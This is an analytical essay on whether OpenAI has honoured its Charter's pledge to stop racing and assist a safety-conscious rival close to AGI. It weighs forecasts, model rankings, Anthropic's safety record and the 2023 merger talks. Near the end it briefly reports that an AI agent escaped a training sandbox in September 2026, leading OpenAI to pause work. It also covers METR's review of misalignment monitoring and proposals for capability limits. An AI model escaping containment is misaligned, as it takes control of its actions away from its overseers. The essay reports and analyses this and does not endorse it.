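On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The assist clause is not among them, and Altman did not mention the Charter. Many outlets reported that OpenAI had deleted or reversed the pledge. In its article on the *New Yorker* investigation, gentic.news likewise implied that the clause was gone, writing that OpenAI's original governing documents "once contained" it.

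In June 2026 OpenAI still had the Charter on its website with the assist clause intact, below a line describing the Charter as "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". The regulators' conditions were also still in effect, and taking the page down would have broken California's condition. It is wrong to call the pledge "reversed", since Altman did not promise to keep competing with a rival that was close to AGI.

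The outlets had some reason to be confused. In its public policy agenda of 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its work "is guided by five core principles", meaning the new ones. OpenAI was therefore presenting two sets of principles as the guide to its work, without explaining which took priority if they conflicted. Altman had promised in April to be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". If the 2026 principles were meant to replace the Charter, OpenAI had not kept that promise. If they weren't, it could have said so in one sentence.

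Insiders say the Charter no longer guides OpenAI's behaviour, according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker*'s reporting. If they are right, OpenAI could be meeting California's condition by publishing the Charter while failing Delaware's by not using it.

### What the new text weakened

The passage in the 2026 principles closest to the assist clause is under "Resilience". Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure serious alignment, safety or societal problems are sufficiently solved "before proceeding further with our work".

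Altman's 2026 version is a weaker promise than the Charter's, with "we expect" in place of "we commit". Under the Charter, OpenAI would give way to another project, which would then presumably build AGI first. Under the 2026 version, OpenAI would hold back for a while, work on the problem with others, and then resume its own attempt. The new version also gives no example of a triggering condition, whereas the Charter's example at least gives outsiders a number to compare with forecasts.

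The new passage is broader in some ways. It could apply when OpenAI is in the lead or when no laboratory is close to AGI, and it does not require OpenAI's partners to be value-aligned. In the earlier example with chances of 60% and 70%, OpenAI could keep racing under the narrow reading of the assist clause. Under the 2026 passage, it might pause and work with the other laboratory if serious safety problems remained. A pause by the leader could do more to calm a race than a losing laboratory giving up. But Altman described such cooperation as something OpenAI expects to need, and OpenAI would again decide when it was needed.

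On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman took the idea further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want the laboratories to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

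The proposal responds to the same fear as the assist clause, that a careful laboratory will fall behind a careless one. The clause has one laboratory drop out and help another, while the proposal would let all of them keep competing but have them slow down at the same points. It is also unfinished in much the same way. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Most of the proposal depends on rivals agreeing. The exception is Altman and Brockman's statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future, which they called a commitment that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make.

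## Has OpenAI broken the pledge, as its critics say?

Altman and Brockman's November proposal assumes that OpenAI will keep competing. Some critics say it should already have stopped. The best-known version of the charge is a post of 8 March 2026 on the blog mlumiste.com, which got more than 400 points on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The blogger's argument runs roughly as follows:

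1. The Charter is still OpenAI's official policy.
2. Altman's own forecasts put AGI about two years away.
3. Rivals' models rank above OpenAI's on arena.ai, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.
4. Those rivals are safety-conscious.
5. So OpenAI should stop competing and start assisting.

The blogger is right that the Charter is still official. Using Altman's forecasts also makes sense, because OpenAI can't easily dismiss them as alarmism. But Altman was predicting when AGI would arrive, whereas the Charter's example condition is about one rival's chance of building it. Someone who thinks that AGI is two years away and that OpenAI will probably build it first can accept the first two premises without concluding that OpenAI must help a rival. The blogger therefore needs the ranking to show that a particular rival is likely enough to build AGI.

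### Is AGI two years away?

Forecasters have moved towards the blogger's view since March. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project reported that all the update's authors expect AI to become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

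That is a higher bar than the Charter's "most economically valuable work", and the start of 2028 is little more than a year away. These forecasters would presumably put the chance of AGI within the Charter's full two years above one half.

Others expect AGI to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Both milestones are also more demanding than the Charter's definition of AGI. But if Erdil is roughly right, probably no laboratory meets the Charter's example condition, because one rival's chance of success can't exceed the chance that anyone succeeds.

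OpenAI's own plans are closer to the short forecasts. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's leaders as believing that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction of our research", alongside human researchers. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. Such a researcher would not necessarily meet the Charter's definition of AGI, but a company that expects one soon can hardly argue that the late stage of AGI development is too remote to think about.

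### Is a rival ahead?

The arena.ai ranking is weak evidence of how close a model is to AGI. It measures which answers people prefer, and a model can write better answers than its competitors without being any closer to doing most jobs on its own.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, offers a more informative comparison because it runs models through a range of benchmarks. In November 2026 it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra close behind and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. So OpenAI still trails a rival, as the blogger said in March, but not by much.

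The lead also changes hands quickly. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the same index while only selected users had access. Twelve days later, on 9 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Such a short lead is weak evidence of who will build AGI within two years, and the rankings cover only models that the laboratories have released or shown to testers.

Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within two years. For one rival to have a better-than-even chance of building it first, that rival would have to beat OpenAI and every other laboratory in more than 62.5% of the cases in which anybody builds AGI (0.5 ÷ 0.8). With three companies trading first place within a month, it is hard to give any of them odds that good.

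The critics have a stronger case if "success" includes finishing second or third. Anthropic and Google could then each have a chance not far below 80%, if the leading laboratories are only months apart. But OpenAI's chance would be about as high, so the critics would also need the broad reading of "before we do". This version of the charge is coherent, but it depends on a forecast that AGI will arrive soon and on both broad readings, and OpenAI can reject any of the three without obvious bad faith.

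OpenAI would find it harder to defend not checking whether a rival is close to AGI. A promise to act when a rival gets close implies some effort to notice, and if OpenAI doesn't make that effort, it could break the pledge without meaning to. It could answer much of the criticism by publishing even a rough estimate of its rivals' chances of reaching AGI.

### Is Anthropic safety-conscious?

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. It leads the Artificial Analysis ranking, and its chief executive once fought to keep the assist clause.

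Anthropic's record is more mixed than the blogger's argument requires. In February 2026, weeks before the blog post, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It might still pause, but it no longer promises to do so alone. This matters on the stricter reading of "safety-conscious", which depends on conduct.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what a safe company would do. The charge also differs from the Charter's test, because a company can take a danger seriously and still fail to control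 it.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a more detailed assessment in October 2026, which reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned goals. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

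METR's agreement therefore does little to support the blogger's argument. The assist clause would apply when a rival's models were close to AGI, and by then limited abilities would no longer be a reason to think those models safe. But Anthropic did write a risk report and give outside reviewers material that it withheld from the public, as a company that takes safety seriously would.

Anthropic probably qualifies if the test is its attitude, but it is a doubtful case if the test is what it would do under pressure. It would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that Anthropic fails even the attitude test. By mid-September 2026, OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to its policy chief, Chris Lehane, in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Critics would also be inconsistent if they thought Anthropic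 was unsafe but wanted OpenAI's researchers to help it build AGI first.

### Did Altman announce the triggering condition himself?

In June 2025 Altman wrote about artificial superintelligence in "The Gentle Singularity", a post on his personal blog: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Farrow and Marantz commented in *The New Yorker* that, according to the Charter, this was "arguably the moment when OpenAI might stop competing" and start working with other companies. thezvi quotes their passage as a good summary of how Altman's tone had changed. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman also predicted that "we'll all get better stuff" and treated the unsolved problem of aligning AI more as an inconvenience than as a deadly threat.

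Farrow and Marantz were right to hedge the claim with both "arguably" and "might". Altman was describing the whole field and did not say that any rival was ahead of OpenAI or likely to succeed within two years. If a takeoff had started, OpenAI could have been leading it.

Having said publicly that the takeoff is under way, OpenAI's chief executive can't easily defend the company later by arguing that the late stage of AGI development has not begun.

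Some critics go further and say that OpenAI breaks the pledge whenever it races at all. The Charter doesn't support this, since OpenAI also says there that it must stay at the cutting edge, and a pledge to stop competing only makes sense if OpenAI is competing. But a company can stay at the cutting edge without skimping on safety work. If OpenAI skimps because it fears coming second, it is doing what the pledge was written to prevent, even if no rival has come close enough to AGI for OpenAI to owe it help.

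### The merger talks of 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023. While he was out, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, according to Gizmodo. Altman returned four days after he was fired, after 738 employees signed a petition threatening to leave unless he did.

The account comes from Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board at the time and was later deposed in Musk's lawsuit. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". The talks soon collapsed over what Sutskever called "practical obstacles". Marketing AI Institute thinks these probably involved the companies' agreements with their investors. Sutskever also said that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea, and that one of them, Helen Toner,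 had suggested it. Toner disputed this on social media.

It is unclear whether anyone involved invoked the assist clause. The clause did not fit the circumstances well, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight months earlier and most observers thought OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic. So OpenAI did not break the pledge when the talks failed, nor would a merger have fulfilled it.

The episode is better evidence of how hard the pledge would be to carry out. The directors were willing to consider handing OpenAI to a competitor, but they could not replace its chief executive without most of the staff threatening to leave. Much of what OpenAI could offer a rival is its researchers' skill, and the board can't make them work for somebody else. But the crisis would have been an unusually bad time to attempt a transfer, and staff might react differently to one that their chief executive supported.

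### Has OpenAI acted against the pledge's purpose?

This charge has more support, though much of the evidence is indirect. In 2019 OpenAI gave Microsoft a veto over mergers, which made the fullest forms of assistance harder, regardless of what Altman knew about the provision. OpenAI's treatment of another safety promise is also relevant.

In 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping control of AI systems smarter than people. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told *The New Yorker*, as quoted by thezvi, that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the promise covered only the compute secured by then and OpenAI kept buying computers afterwards. But growth alone would explain the gap only if OpenAI's total had become 10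 to 20 times as large.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Murati replied that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year. It disputes a related claim that it kept the better hardware for work that made money.

None of this breaches the assist clause, but it is a reason to doubt that OpenAI would keep it. The clause is much vaguer than the promise to the team, which included a number. OpenAI could also lose its business by honoring the clause, whereas the promise to the team would have taken a fraction of its computing power.

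The people deciding would also have a lot to lose. Brockman testified in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. A stake that large might make it hard for even someone who sincerely believed in the pledge to judge a rival's chances fairly.

Some evidence also supports OpenAI. In September 2026 it paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. OpenAI says it did this "at a real competitive cost", Constantin reports. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Eleven days is short, the claim about cost is OpenAI's own, and the reason for the pause was an accident in its own laboratory, not a rival's progress. But companies in a race have reason to avoid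 any such delay, and OpenAI accepted this one when its closest competitors were within weeks of overtaking it.

### OpenAI's case for continuing to compete

OpenAI has defended competition in general terms but has not presented this as an answer to these critics. In a statement on 30 November 2026, it wrote that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". Elsewhere it has said that the safer future is one where power is "broadly distributed".

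Altman made a similar argument on 14 September, when he named the two biggest risks facing AI's future as losing control of AI and concentrating too much power (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). The assist clause addresses the first risk but could make the second worse. If OpenAI joined Anthropic, one organisation would have the skills and computers of both, and the public would have one fewer competitor to turn to if that organisation behaved badly.

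This is a serious objection to the clause, but OpenAI was already worried about concentrated power when it wrote the Charter, and it made the pledge anyway. If its leaders now think that the danger outweighs the benefit of ending a race, they have a reason to change the pledge openly, but the objection doesn't justify ignoring the pledge while it stands.

Competition among a few companies doesn't spread power very widely either. OpenAI has written that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic architecture of society. Rivals can check one another's power only while they are fairly evenly matched, which is also when each has the most reason to rush. The full benefits of close competition therefore come with some of the pressure that the assist clause was meant to relieve.

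OpenAI's answer is that shared standards could reduce competitive pressure while everyone keeps competing. Altman said in an interview that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with safety risks (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Two days later, according to 李's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, he argued that companies should not sacrifice safety to competitive pressure. He also said that "pacing" AI means going slower than the technical maximum without stopping. OpenAI had begun writing safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, before starting training runs that it expected to make its models much more capable. Altman wanted other laboratories to do the same, and to set up a standards body without waiting for legislation.

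OpenAI has since called for common measurements and incident reporting. According to The Decoder, it also wants an international body with the power to slow AI development.

Shared standards have advantages over stepping aside. They could restrain a careless laboratory, which the assist clause does not do, and nobody would have to predict who was going to win. But they need agreement from companies that have strong reasons to bargain for rules that suit them, they could raise antitrust problems, and they would not rule out a close finish between two laboratories. Standards might make the pledge less necessary, but OpenAI has not promised to replace the pledge with them, and most of them do not exist yet.

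For now, OpenAI cooperates with its rivals on specific dangers and competes with them on nearly everything else. On 5 December 2026, it published a joint statement with Anthropic about weaknesses in cryptography that they had found with AI and reported to the government. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in the research, and neither offered to help the other build AGI.
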